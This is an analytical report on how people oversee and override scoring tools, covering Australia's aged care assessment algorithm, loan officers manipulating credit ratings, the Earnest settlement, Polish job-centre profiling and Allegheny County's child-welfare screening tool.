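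An overly generous award also harms other people when money is limited. At the end of June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for the level of help the government had approved for them. An extra A$20,000 a year that one person doesn't need could have paid for nearly two people at level 1. Assessors meet the applicant but not the others who are waiting, so a sympathetic assessor may be too generous.

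A gap between 20–25% and 60% is strong evidence that something other than need affected the awards, but it doesn't measure how much, because some places have older or frailer populations, or fewer relatives nearby to help. To isolate the effect of the assessor, the department would need to have several assessors independently assess the same people, then compare their answers.

The government's other evidence is weaker. Recipients under the old programme had built up A$4 billion in unspent funds, which Pugh took as a sign that some had received more than they needed. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, went further and said that A$4 billion had been incorrectly allocated, according to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*. But people may leave money unspent because they can't find a carer or are saving it for an emergency. When an MP pointed out that the government had underspent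 by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, Rae blamed providers' limited capacity. A shortage of providers could explain part of both that underspend and the unspent money in people's packages, though the two are different.

The new rules also haven't yet produced equal treatment. The department did not reassess people who moved over from the old programme, so a new applicant can receive a different amount from someone with the same needs who applied two years earlier.

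### The argument for discretion

Fixed rules make the results consistent, but the results can still be wrong. If the rules give too little weight to dementia, for example, everyone with dementia will receive too little support in every state, so comparing states will not reveal the problem.

The best way to find such errors would be to record what care people received at each level and how they fared. According to the article in the Hindustan Times, there is no public evidence that anyone has done this. Instead, experts used assessment answers to estimate how much support a person would need. The article also warns that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate and that these errors compound. If an assessment used three instruments that were each right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time (0.9³), though not every error would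 change the funding level.

Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) argues that the tool, together with co-payments and rising prices, too often speeds up people's decline and sends them to hospital or residential care sooner. If so, some of the savings on home care will lead to larger costs for hospitals and residential care. Because the submission considers these factors together, it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from the tool.

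Whether an override would help depends on how often the tool is wrong and how well assessors can tell. Let *u* be the share of results that are wrong, *t* the share of those that assessors would correct, and *f* the share of right results that they would wrongly change. Overrides reduce the number of wrong results when

*ut* > (1 − *u*)*f*

Suppose the tool gives the wrong result for 100 of 1,000 people, and assessors would correct 60 of those errors. If they also wrongly changed 5% of the 900 correct results, they would add 45 errors, and the total would fall from 100 to 85. If they wrongly changed 10%, they would add 90, and the total would rise to 130.

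The government in effect argues that *f* would be high, because assessors were too generous before. Its critics argue that *u* is high and that a clinician who has met the person can usually tell. Neither side has published figures for either claim. The department could estimate *f* and *u* without changing anyone's funding by asking assessors to record the level they would have chosen and having independent clinicians examine a sample of the disagreements.

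### How far cost explains the ban

There is good evidence that the government wanted to control costs. The government settled the use of the algorithm through the budget process, and Taylor Fry's review lists budget costings among the planned uses of the trial data. In defending the new system, Pugh referred to over-allocation and unspent funds. The department has also said that aged care funding is limited.

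The claim that the government banned overrides to save money is an inference. Before the programme began, the National Aged Care Alliance, a coalition of 43 aged care bodies, wrote that financial considerations had driven the new assessment process "as much (or more)" than a focus on individual people. That is an informed opinion, but from organisations with an interest in higher funding. The released emails and talking points give the wording of the rules and consistency as reasons for the ban, and they include no savings target for it. However, officials blacked out much of the internal discussion and legal advice, so there may still have been one. For Robodebt, by contrast, the budget papers included a figure for the expected savings.

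Rae later said that an opposition bill to restore the override would cost "in the order of $6 to $11 billion" and make people wait about five months longer. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) calls these claims unsubstantiated. The largest gap between neighbouring levels is A$20,000 a year, so A$6 billion would be enough to raise at least 300,000 people by one level for a year, about three-quarters of everyone on an ongoing package. Spread over four years, it would cover 75,000 people at a time, which is more plausible but still a large number.

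Rae also said that only a "small number of people" had needs the tool didn't capture neatly. The two statements are compatible if he expected assessors to override the tool mostly when it was right. His cost estimate therefore depends on an assumption about assessors' judgement, and the public can't check the estimate without knowing that assumption.

### What the internal reviews can show

An older person who disagrees with her funding level has 28 days to ask the department for a review. Between November and the Senate hearing, the department received about 800 requests, finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24 of those, or 13%. SBS later reported 989 requests and 606 finalised cases, of which 132, or 22%, "needed reassessing". If both counts defined a changed decision the same way, the department changed 108 of the 425 cases it finalised in between, or 25%.

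None of these percentages measures the tool's error rate. The 989 requests equal only 1.6% of the 60,709 ongoing classifications the department approved in the March 2026 quarter alone, and the people who make requests are unlikely to be typical, as with the nH Predict appeals.

The 606 finalised cases may also include requests that people withdrew or sent in too late. If there were 200 such requests, the department would have changed 132 of the 406 cases it decided, or 33%.

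The larger difficulty is that a review seems to apply the same rules as the original decision. If a woman's answers are accurate and the rules place her at level 4, a reviewer who follows section 81-10 can't award level 5, however badly she needs it. An unsuccessful review may therefore show only that the assessor entered the right answers. Even if the department reviewed every assessment this way, it would learn how often assessors made mistakes but not how often the rules assign people the wrong level.

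Critics also point to the rise in review requests, from 178 in 2024–25 to 989. This fits their view that the new system produces worse results, but the rise probably also reflects assessors' inability to override the tool. An assessor who could override it might have corrected a bad result before the older person saw it. Now the older person has to request a review.

### Attempts to restore human judgement

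The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into the tool in April 2026. In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission called human oversight essential to protecting older people. From 29 June, the department let delegates who found a clear error in the answers send the assessment back to the assessor.

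On 2 July, the Senate passed a bill from Anne Ruston, the opposition health spokeswoman, to restore the override. The Greens, Pocock and the right-wing party One Nation supported it, according to The Nationals' *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, and only the governing Labor party voted against. The same morning, Rae promised instead to let delegates refer difficult cases to the System Governor, the head of the department, who could change the result.

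Labor, which has a majority in the House of Representatives, shut down debate on the bill there in August. Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026) quotes Labor senator Anita Green as saying that "unfettered discretion" for assessors would risk undermining fairness and slowing access to care. Waiting times had been falling under the existing rules. People with medium priority waited five to six months for funding at the end of June, down from eight to nine. But the government had also released 83,000 extra places in 2025–26, so the improvement doesn't show that fixed rules are faster.

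By December 2026, there were four possible ways to change a result:

| Route | Who can change the result | What it can correct | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return to the assessor | The assessor, by correcting the answers | Clear errors in the answers | In use since 29 June 2026 |
| Internal review | The department, if the older person asks | Errors in the answers or in applying the rules | In use |
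| Escalation | The System Governor | Results that don't suit exceptional circumstances | Expected in January 2027 |
| Override under Ruston's bill | Qualified assessors | Any level or priority they judge wrong | Passed the Senate, stalled in the House |

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life quoted him as saying the department might still not "understand key components of the legal framework it created". The talking points of a year earlier, by contrast, had assured assessment organisations that the ban rested on "clear legal guidance".

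Anderson also called the tool a "technological black box". In an internal email in October 2025, an official had written that it was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it, but acknowledged that the published rules left out the equations for the third layer, the compounding factors. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. He found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, one on explaining automated decisions and publishing the rules behind them, the other on having a body to audit them.

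The department defended the tool by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to refine the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one complaint in his report, from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease but was given a low priority and faced a wait of 10 to 11 months. This one case does not show how common such results are.

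Anderson recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports that he also found the department had not checked that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. This gives the government some reason for caution, since an unqualified assessor might override the tool badly. But such an assessor might also answer the tool's questions badly, so the department needs to check qualifications even if it keeps the ban on overrides.

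A Senate committee supported the Ombudsman's position in an interim report a month later. It made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms. Another was a review of what older people pay towards their care (Cedar News, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*, 2026). The recommendations don't bind the government, which has kept to its plan for escalation.

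Escalation would restore some discretion but give it to someone who has never met the older person. Anderson doubted that escalation would be enough. The department approves roughly 240,000 classifications a year, so if delegates referred just 1% of them, the System Governor would receive about 2,400 cases. The head of a large department can't read that many files and would presumably have to rely on staff who are also responsible for the budget. Delegates would also need time to prepare each case. If referrals took weeks and rarely succeeded, delegates would have as little reason to make them as naviHealth's case managers had to ask for extra days.

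The government has also ordered an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027.

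## Loan officers who can influence the scores they work with

Australia's aged care assessors can't overrule the algorithm, but they type in the answers it uses. Loan officers at one large European bank were in the same position, and they also earned more when an application passed.

The best causal evidence on how such incentives affect decisions comes from lending. A lender learns within months or years whether a borrower stops paying, whereas an insurer may never find out whether a patient needed the treatment it refused. Lenders have also let researchers run randomised experiments on real applications. But rejected applicants have no loan to repay, so researchers can identify bad loans much more easily than mistaken refusals.

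### Changing the data until the loan passes

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank relied only on "hard" information, meaning facts that someone can record and check, such as income and debts. A loan officer entered these facts, and the software returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). If the rating was worse than a threshold, the system rejected the application. The officer could not override the rejection, but she could change the data and request a new rating.

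Her pay gave her a reason to do so. Her bonus, which could reach 25% of her salary, depended on how much she lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid. The fee for a successful application was about 20 times the extra amount she earned for improving a rating by one point, so she had most to gain from moving an application across the threshold. Managers also ranked the officers at least once a week.

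On 4 May 2009, an officer entered a customer's application for a €4,000 loan. The customer had debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one point worse than the threshold of 11. The officer raised the recorded income to €1,950 and cut the recorded debts to €10,000, which produced a rating of 11. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again, so the officer put them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

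Officers generally didn't know that anyone could see their earlier attempts. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, but a little-used risk management database had stored all 442,255.

An officer who scores an application again may only be correcting a typing mistake. To tell corrections from manipulation, Berg and colleagues studied what happened when the bank tightened the threshold from 14 to 11 on 1 January 2009. The bank did this because of the financial crisis and left the officers' targets unchanged. An application with a first rating of 12 would have passed in December and failed in January. After the change, officers made an average of 0.83 more attempts on applications with that first rating. The number of attempts barely changed for applications that passed under either threshold. The new threshold would not have made typing mistakes more common in one group than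 in the other.

The researchers also looked at which loans went bad. If officers had only been correcting mistakes, two loans with the same final rating should have been about equally risky, however many attempts each had taken. At the threshold, they were not:

| | Threshold of 14 (2008) | Threshold of 11 (from 2009) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average attempts when the first rating only just passed | 2.09 | 1.93 |
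| Average attempts when the first rating only just failed | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Default rate at the threshold rating after one or two attempts | 7.09% | 7.83% |
| Default rate at the threshold rating after more than two attempts | 12.15% | 10.11% |

These are defaults within 12 months. At other ratings, the number of attempts made no significant difference. Loans also defaulted more often if the officer had spent little time on each attempt, or had lowered the figures entered for the customer's debts and expenses. Leaving out a debt is easier than inventing income, because income must be documented.

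The changes made the ratings least reliable at the threshold, where the bank most needed to know who would repay. The first rating still helped predict default, but the improvement between the first rating and the last did not, so the bank learned nothing useful about the borrower from the new figures. The false figures also stayed in its records. If the bank later fitted a new model to them, customers who really owed €10,000 would look riskier than they were, because some people recorded as owing €10,000 had owed much more.

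A later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread, and officers with poor results did more of it towards the end of the year.

The researchers inferred manipulation from patterns across many loans, so they can't say which particular changes were false. They also had no comparison group of officers with a different kind of bonus. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) provides that comparison with a controlled experiment in which a bank paid some of its officers by the volume they lent. Those officers made 31% more loans, and the default rate on their loans rose by 24%, although the loans looked no riskier on paper.

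Some applicants probably benefited from the manipulation at the European bank. With the threshold at 11, about 90% of the borrowers who reached that rating after more than two attempts did not default within a year, and the bank would have rejected many of them on their original figures. Others took on debt they couldn't repay, but loan officers earned their fee whether or not the borrower could repay.

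### A model that relied on checks nobody recorded

The officers in Agarwal and Ben-David's experiment also gave more weight to hard information when they approved loans. The American mortgage market went through a similar change before the 2008 financial crisis, as lenders increasingly securitised their loans, which means they bundled them together and sold investors the right to the repayments. Investors saw hard information, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. They did not see "soft" information, such as whether her job was secure or whether she expected large bills, two examples from the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*. A lender that keeps a loan loses money if it overlooks such things, but a lender that sells the loan passes most of that loss to investors.

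Suppose 1,000 people with the same credit score apply for a mortgage. Half have secure jobs, and 4% of them would default. The other half have insecure jobs, and 20% of them would default. A bank that keeps its loans calls each applicant's employer and lends only to the 500 people with secure jobs. Twenty of them default, so a model fitted to these loans predicts a 4% chance of default for people with this score.

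The bank then starts selling its loans. The telephone calls still cost money, but investors now bear the losses from defaults, so the bank stops calling and lends to all 1,000 applicants. The model predicts 40 defaults, but 120 applicants default, 20 of those with secure jobs and 100 of the rest. The applicants and their scores are the same as before. The model fails because the 4% rate depended on calls that nobody had entered in the data.

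A new model fitted to the later loans would correctly predict a default rate of 12%. But if the bank used that model to set interest rates, it would charge the people with secure jobs for three times their actual risk of default.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, found evidence of this process in securitised subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records) issued between 1997 and 2006. Over time, lenders came to base interest rates only on the facts they reported to investors. A model fitted to loans from the years with little securitisation predicted too few defaults on later loans, especially among borrowers for whom soft information mattered most.

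This evidence is observational, and much else changed in the housing market over those years. Default models have also failed when private securitisation hardly existed, so loan sales can't be the only cause. But a fall in house prices, for example, would not explain why lenders had stopped using unreported information to set their rates.

### Scores that made committees decide

At BancaMia, a Colombian bank, by contrast, scores led staff to make better use of what they already knew. The bank lends to very small businesses, most of which have no audited accounts. A loan officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime and multiplying by the average price of a meal. The officer then discusses the application with the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. If this committee can't decide, it either sends the officer to collect more information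 or refers the application to a regional manager, whose basic salary is at least four times a loan officer's.

Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, ran a four-month trial in eight of the bank's branches. A consulting firm had built a model that estimated each applicant's risk of default from information already in the application file. When a committee began to discuss an application, a research assistant in the room used a random number generator to choose one of three procedures:

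- The committee decided without a score.
- The committee saw the score before it started.
- The committee made a provisional decision, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards and could then change its mind.

Without scores, committees reached a decision on 89% of applications. Scores raised this by 4.6 percentage points, which cut the number of undecided cases by about two-fifths. Committees also spent about 45 seconds longer per application, compared with an average of under five minutes without scores. The extra time went mainly to the applications that were hardest to decide.

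The third procedure separates the effect of the score's content from the effect of knowing that it was coming. Committees that expected a score were 3.9 percentage points more likely to make a provisional decision than committees that didn't. After they saw it, the difference was 5.2 points. Three-quarters of the difference appeared before they saw the score, so the score's content can't explain that part, and committees almost never reversed a provisional decision. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that expecting the score gave members more reason to use the information they already had.

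It isn't clear exactly why the scores had this effect. A score might deter an officer from exaggerating a friend's prospects, because the branch manager could compare the officer's account with it. Or committees might have been bolder because they expected to be able to cite the score if the loan went bad. The bank didn't tie pay to the scores, so members may have responded to them because they wanted to look competent.

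The scores also moved decisions down the hierarchy. Committees referred 48% fewer applications to regional managers, which gave the branches more "real authority" in Aghion and Tirole's terms. In most of the other cases where software scored people, it reduced junior staff's real authority.

Officers at BancaMia had less reason to manipulate data than those at the European bank. The score did not approve or reject anyone automatically, and bonuses depended on loan performance as well as the number of loans the branch made. These differences may explain why scores worked better in Colombia, but the banks differed in many other ways.

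The effect on decisions disappeared by the third month, because committees had begun to decide just as often without scores. The researchers think members had learned to work out the scores for themselves. Randomly showing scores had no significant effect on defaults. Defaults fell and profits rose only in a comparison between the eight branches and similar branches outside the trial, which is weaker evidence. The trial also provides little evidence about people whom lenders turn away, since committees without scores rejected only 0.3% of the applications they decided.

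### When adjusting the model helped

Paravisini and Schoar tested the effect of giving a score to people who already made their own decisions. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) instead studied people who already relied on a score, and tested the effect of giving them more freedom to depart from it. The researchers worked with Credit2B, a company whose software rates businesses for suppliers that let their customers pay later. For each customer, the software recommends a credit limit, the most the supplier should let the customer owe. The suppliers' staff had some freedom to choose a different limit, but their employers monitored and restricted these changes.

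In November 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. They instructed these suppliers to use it if they had private information about a customer. For example, a flour supplier might know that a small bakery with no published accounts has just won a contract with local schools, and raise the bakery's limit from $10,000 to $15,000.

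Suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommendations, and over the next three months their customers' payment records and credit scores improved more than those of the other suppliers' customers. The improvement came entirely from private firms that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. The extra discretion made no difference for listed companies or for private firms that used social media, apparently because the software already had access to enough information about them.

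Discretion made credit risk worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for, but the suppliers with the slider also received more orders in later months. A supplier may sensibly accept a greater risk of late payment to win a customer's business, and software that predicts only late payment can't make that trade-off. But a salesperson chasing a target could behave the same way. Costello and colleagues could not observe what individual staff were paid for, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

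The data end in February 2019, too early to show the long-run results of the larger credit limits. The experiment compared suppliers that had more discretion with suppliers that had less, and did not compare people with the software. Costello was on Credit2B's advisory board.

*Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, found that loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than those approved by staff. The staff did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was larger at thresholds where the employees' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's.

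People add most when they have information that the software lacks, and a difficult case doesn't necessarily give them any. A car loan can be complex even when the lender knows only what is on the buyer's form, while a supplier who deals with the same bakery every week may learn things that no database contains. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the slider experiment, in which people helped most with the customers that were hardest to assess.

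*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. It studies a financial technology company in which loan officers make the final decision after receiving an AI model's recommendation. The officers' decisions added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, and less when their interests conflicted with the company's.

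Encouraging loan officers to question an AI's recommendations can matter, as well as allowing them to. In a field experiment published as *The Power of Disagreement*, officers who were urged to do so made more accurate and fairer decisions than those who accepted the recommendations automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Tian Lu, a researcher at Arizona State University, found that disagreeing with the AI sometimes helped both the lender and the borrower.

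### Earnest's overrides and automatic refusals

In these experiments, more discretion sometimes produced better loans. The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that discretion at Earnest, an American student lender, also meant similar applicants could get different decisions. In July 2025, the company agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the allegations (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denies breaking the law, and because it settled, no court will decide whether it did.

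The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement with Earnest, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains allegations about both the company's software and its staff. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default. An applicant with a steady job and no missed payments could therefore get a worse score because other borrowers from her college had defaulted. The attorney general alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. The settlement doesn't give the size of the difference.

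Earnest also used "knockout rules" to reject applicants before assessing whether they could repay. Until June 2023, one rule automatically rejected anyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident (green card holder). A doctor on a temporary work visa, for example, would have been rejected regardless of her income.

Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve every exception to the model's results. But the attorney general alleged that, in practice, underwriters (the employees who assess applications) could change both the decision and the interest rate until 2018, and that the company had no standard way of recording when they did. A five-page list set out what underwriters should consider but not how much weight to give each factor. For instance, an underwriter could offer a discount to someone at a top law firm even if the model's score indicated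 a higher rate. Staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

Some of these judgements may have continued to affect lending after underwriters could no longer make them. According to the allegations, Earnest designed its model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce its earlier decisions on refinancing. A model that learns from past approvals instead of repayments will rate lawyers as better borrowers if underwriters favoured them, even after the lender ends overrides.

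Rejected applicants could also get the wrong explanation. US law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and Earnest's staff chose these from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out reasons connected with education, such as the cohort default rate, so employees picked another available reason. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had rejected the applicant, but could not see how the scoring model had reached its result. The Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit had a similar problem.

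Earnest agreed to stop using the cohort default rate and a separate ranking of colleges, and to drop the green-card rule. It must test its models and knockout rules for discrimination every year, and let employees report concerns about bias without punishment. It may still allow overrides, but it must have controls to prevent discriminatory ones and keep a record of each decision for at least four years. For every application, it must store the model's prediction, how staff used it and, for loans Earnest made, whether the borrower repaid. Earnest could use these records to check whether its underwriters' exceptions were better than the model's recommendations.

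### Why lenders limit overrides

Lenders restrict overrides partly because an employee can profit from a loan that loses the lender money. Suppose a loan earns a bank €600 if the borrower repays and costs it €6,000 if she defaults. If *p* is the chance of default, the bank breaks even when

*p* × 6,000 = (1 − *p*) × 600

which gives a *p* of about 9.1%. An officer who receives €60 for each loan gains from making it whatever *p* is. If these invented amounts applied to the European bank's loans at the threshold of 11, an average loan entered once or twice would have earned about €83, and one entered more than twice would have lost about €67.

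A cap on the number of overrides would limit such losses, but it would not make officers choose the right applicants. An officer whose fee rises with the size of the loan has reason to save her overrides for the largest loans rather than for the applicants she knows most about. Similarly, Berg and colleagues found that officers made about 12% more attempts for a loan of €20,665 than for one of €10,000.

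Banning overrides altogether doesn't remove discretion either. The European bank banned them, and its officers changed the data instead. The bank could have caught this by routinely checking the archive of earlier attempts, or discouraged it by reducing bonuses when loans went bad.

Lenders also need to treat similar applicants alike and be able to prove it, which would have been hard for Earnest without records of its exceptions. Unrecorded overrides also make the model hard to improve, because when loans go bad, the lender can't tell whether the error came from the model or the staff.

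Strict limits on departing from a score mainly harm applicants about whom the databases hold little information. Costello and colleagues report that some suppliers' staff had to follow Credit2B's recommendation strictly, while others could depart from it by a limited amount without asking a senior manager. A strict rule loses nothing for a listed company that the databases already cover well, but for the bakery with no published accounts, it discards what the supplier knows about the school contract. If staff may never depart from a score, the score in effect becomes the decision, a problem that the EU's highest court has since addressed in a ruling on credit scores.

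Lenders could therefore allow more overrides where the software has little data and staff know the customer directly, if staff pay also depends on whether the customer repays. The slider experiment supports allowing more overrides in those cases, and the studies of officers' incentives support tying pay to repayment, but none of them tested the two together.

A lender that records every override can check the outcomes of only some of them. If an officer approves someone the model would have refused, the bank can see whether the borrower repays, but if she refuses someone the model would have approved, there is no loan to observe. A bank that judged its officers by their default rates would therefore notice one who was too generous, while one who turned away good borrowers would look careful.

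## How often reviewers overrule a score, and whether they are right

Lenders can check some of their overrides against repayments. Early figures from Polish job centres show that staff changed the software's result in fewer than one case in 100, but not whether they were right to do so. Better evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a fault gave staff wrong scores on real calls and researchers could later compare those scores with the correct ones.

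### Polish job centres and the 0.58%

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three categories, called profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the government presented the software as an objective replacement for the subjective judgement of staff. Profile 1 was for people likely to find work with little support, and profile 2 gave access to the widest range of services. Profile 3, for those with the poorest prospects, contained about a third of the unemployed. They could get almost no help, because the law excluded them from the regular programmes and few offices ran the special ones meant for them.

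The software used the answers to 24 questions. It took eight from existing records, such as the person's age, sex and time out of work. A counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview by choosing from lists of fixed answers. The software then added up points and recommended a profile. Internal documents show that the ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in profile 2 and 20% in each of the others, so the cut-offs partly reflected a decision about how to divide the budget.

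Counsellors could change the recommended profile. According to ministry figures from 2015, they did this in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done it at least once.

Counsellors who disagreed with the software had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, while those who agreed had nothing more to do. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change. In AlgorithmWatch's article *Poland*, the researcher Jędrzej Niklas reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. These deterrents applied even to correct overrides, just as extra days counted against naviHealth's case managers even when they were justified.

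In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. If a justification took another five minutes to write, disagreeing with the score would have nearly doubled the time spent on the case.

Bonuses may have discouraged some changes too. Job centres that got more people into work received extra money, which they could share among staff. One manager described telling employees to offer training to the most motivated people because this would improve the office's results. Moving someone from profile 3 to profile 2 meant more meetings with a person who was less likely to find a job. One counsellor welcomed profile 3 because it left her more time for people she thought she could help.

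The 0.58% leaves out much of the influence that counsellors had, because they could also change the result without overriding it, like the loan officers who re-entered customers' debts. If a man says he would commute for three hours a day if the pay were good enough, the counsellor has to decide whether to tick the box for willingness to commute, since the form has no box for the condition. Homelessness wasn't on the list of obstacles to finding work. Some counsellors recorded it as "too much competition" or poor health, and some made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile 3 whatever the software calculated.

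The people they assessed could do little about this. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of answers from them, some did not know they had a profile, and nobody could appeal against their profile.

Nobody can say whether 0.58% was too low, because the published figures don't include an independent check of which profiles were wrong. Six changes per 1,000 might have been enough if the software had put almost everyone in a suitable category, but there were signs that it had not. AlgorithmWatch reports that Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

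Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the scheme in the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in law what data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to the government. The ruling did not address whether counsellors had a realistic chance to disagree with the tool. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

### A fault at a child-welfare hotline

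Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Staff decide whether each call needs an investigation, which starts with a social worker visiting the family. In August 2016 the county began using a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to score the calls for staff.

The tool predicts whether the authorities will place each child outside the home and whether someone will report the child again. It scores each prediction from 1 to 20 and shows staff only the highest score among all the children in the call. If any child scores 18 or more for placement, the tool also flags the call for investigation. Staff need a supervisor's approval to close a flagged call, but they need no approval to investigate a call with a low score.

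The fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so the model calculated scores without parts of a family's history. For example, a teacher might report that a boy keeps coming to school hungry. The county has six earlier reports about him, but the query returns none, and the screen shows a score of 12 instead of 18. Staff who relied on the score would see a moderate risk and no flag, but they would find the six reports if they opened the boy's records.

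*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with scores recalculated from corrected data. It excluded calls that staff had no discretion over, such as those about sexual abuse, which the law requires the county to investigate. This left 11,802 calls.

Staff took the tool into account. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have deserved a flag, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%, so they were choosing different calls rather than more.

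Staff also didn't follow the tool blindly. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated calls with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

It is less clear that staff corrected mistaken flags. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as evidence that people were more likely to override a flag when it was wrong, but there were very few wrong flags. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later analysis with a slightly different sample, counted only 41. With 41 calls, an observed rate of 57% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from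 about 42% to 72%, which includes the 66% rate for all flagged calls.

The later analysis also made a stricter comparison, between wrongly flagged calls and similar calls with no flag. A wrong flag probably made an investigation more likely, although the result did not meet the researchers' standard for statistical significance. Investigations of the wrongly flagged calls also seemed less likely to lead to services. Both comparisons can be right if staff gave wrong flags some weight, but less than they gave correct ones.

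Fogliato and colleagues describe this as a possible tendency towards automation bias. It could also reflect an incentive to defer, since staff had to persuade a supervisor before closing a flagged call. Staff corrected low scores, which they could do without approval, but may have accepted wrong flags, which they needed approval to override. The approval rule could explain this pattern, but so could a fear of missing a child in danger, because investigating is the cautious choice in both situations.

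People sometimes lean towards the more lenient option. Fogliato and colleagues mention an earlier study of Maryland courts, where human errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient towards violent offenders and to discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

### What the fault can prove

The fault probably had the largest effect on families with long records, because replacing a number with zero changes nothing for a family with no history. Families with long records may have been at greater risk anyway, so the fault was a weaker test than an ideal experiment, which would have given wrong scores to randomly chosen calls.

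The 2022 analysis supports this concern. Among calls that should have had the same score, those whose displayed score was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of an investigation. Once investigated, they had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or reopening an old case. These families were therefore at greater risk than even the correct score indicated. Staff may have investigated them because of what the caller said, without noticing anything odd about the score.

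This weakens the claim that staff detected errors, but not the finding that they used other information. If they had relied only on the displayed score, a lower score would have led to fewer investigations.

Most of the errors were also small. Even among calls that wrongly lacked a flag, only about 10% had a score off by more than five points. A score of 16 instead of 19 still suggests high risk, so staff often had little to correct.

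The outcomes are also limited because offering services is the agency's own decision and doesn't prove that a child was in danger. If staff closed a call, there was no investigation to show whether they should have. The data can therefore show many unnecessary investigations but few cases where staff closed a call about a child in danger.

### Racial disparities with and without staff

The 2022 analysis also examined whether staff made the tool's effects more equal or less equal. Before the county introduced the tool, staff investigated 68% of calls involving a Black child and 59% of other calls. Afterwards the figures were 62% and 53%, so the gap stayed at nine percentage points.

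The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated the calls with the highest scores, keeping the total number of investigations the same. It would have investigated 66% of calls involving a Black child and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 points. For families in poorer neighbourhoods, the gap would have been 11 points with the tool alone but was one point with staff.

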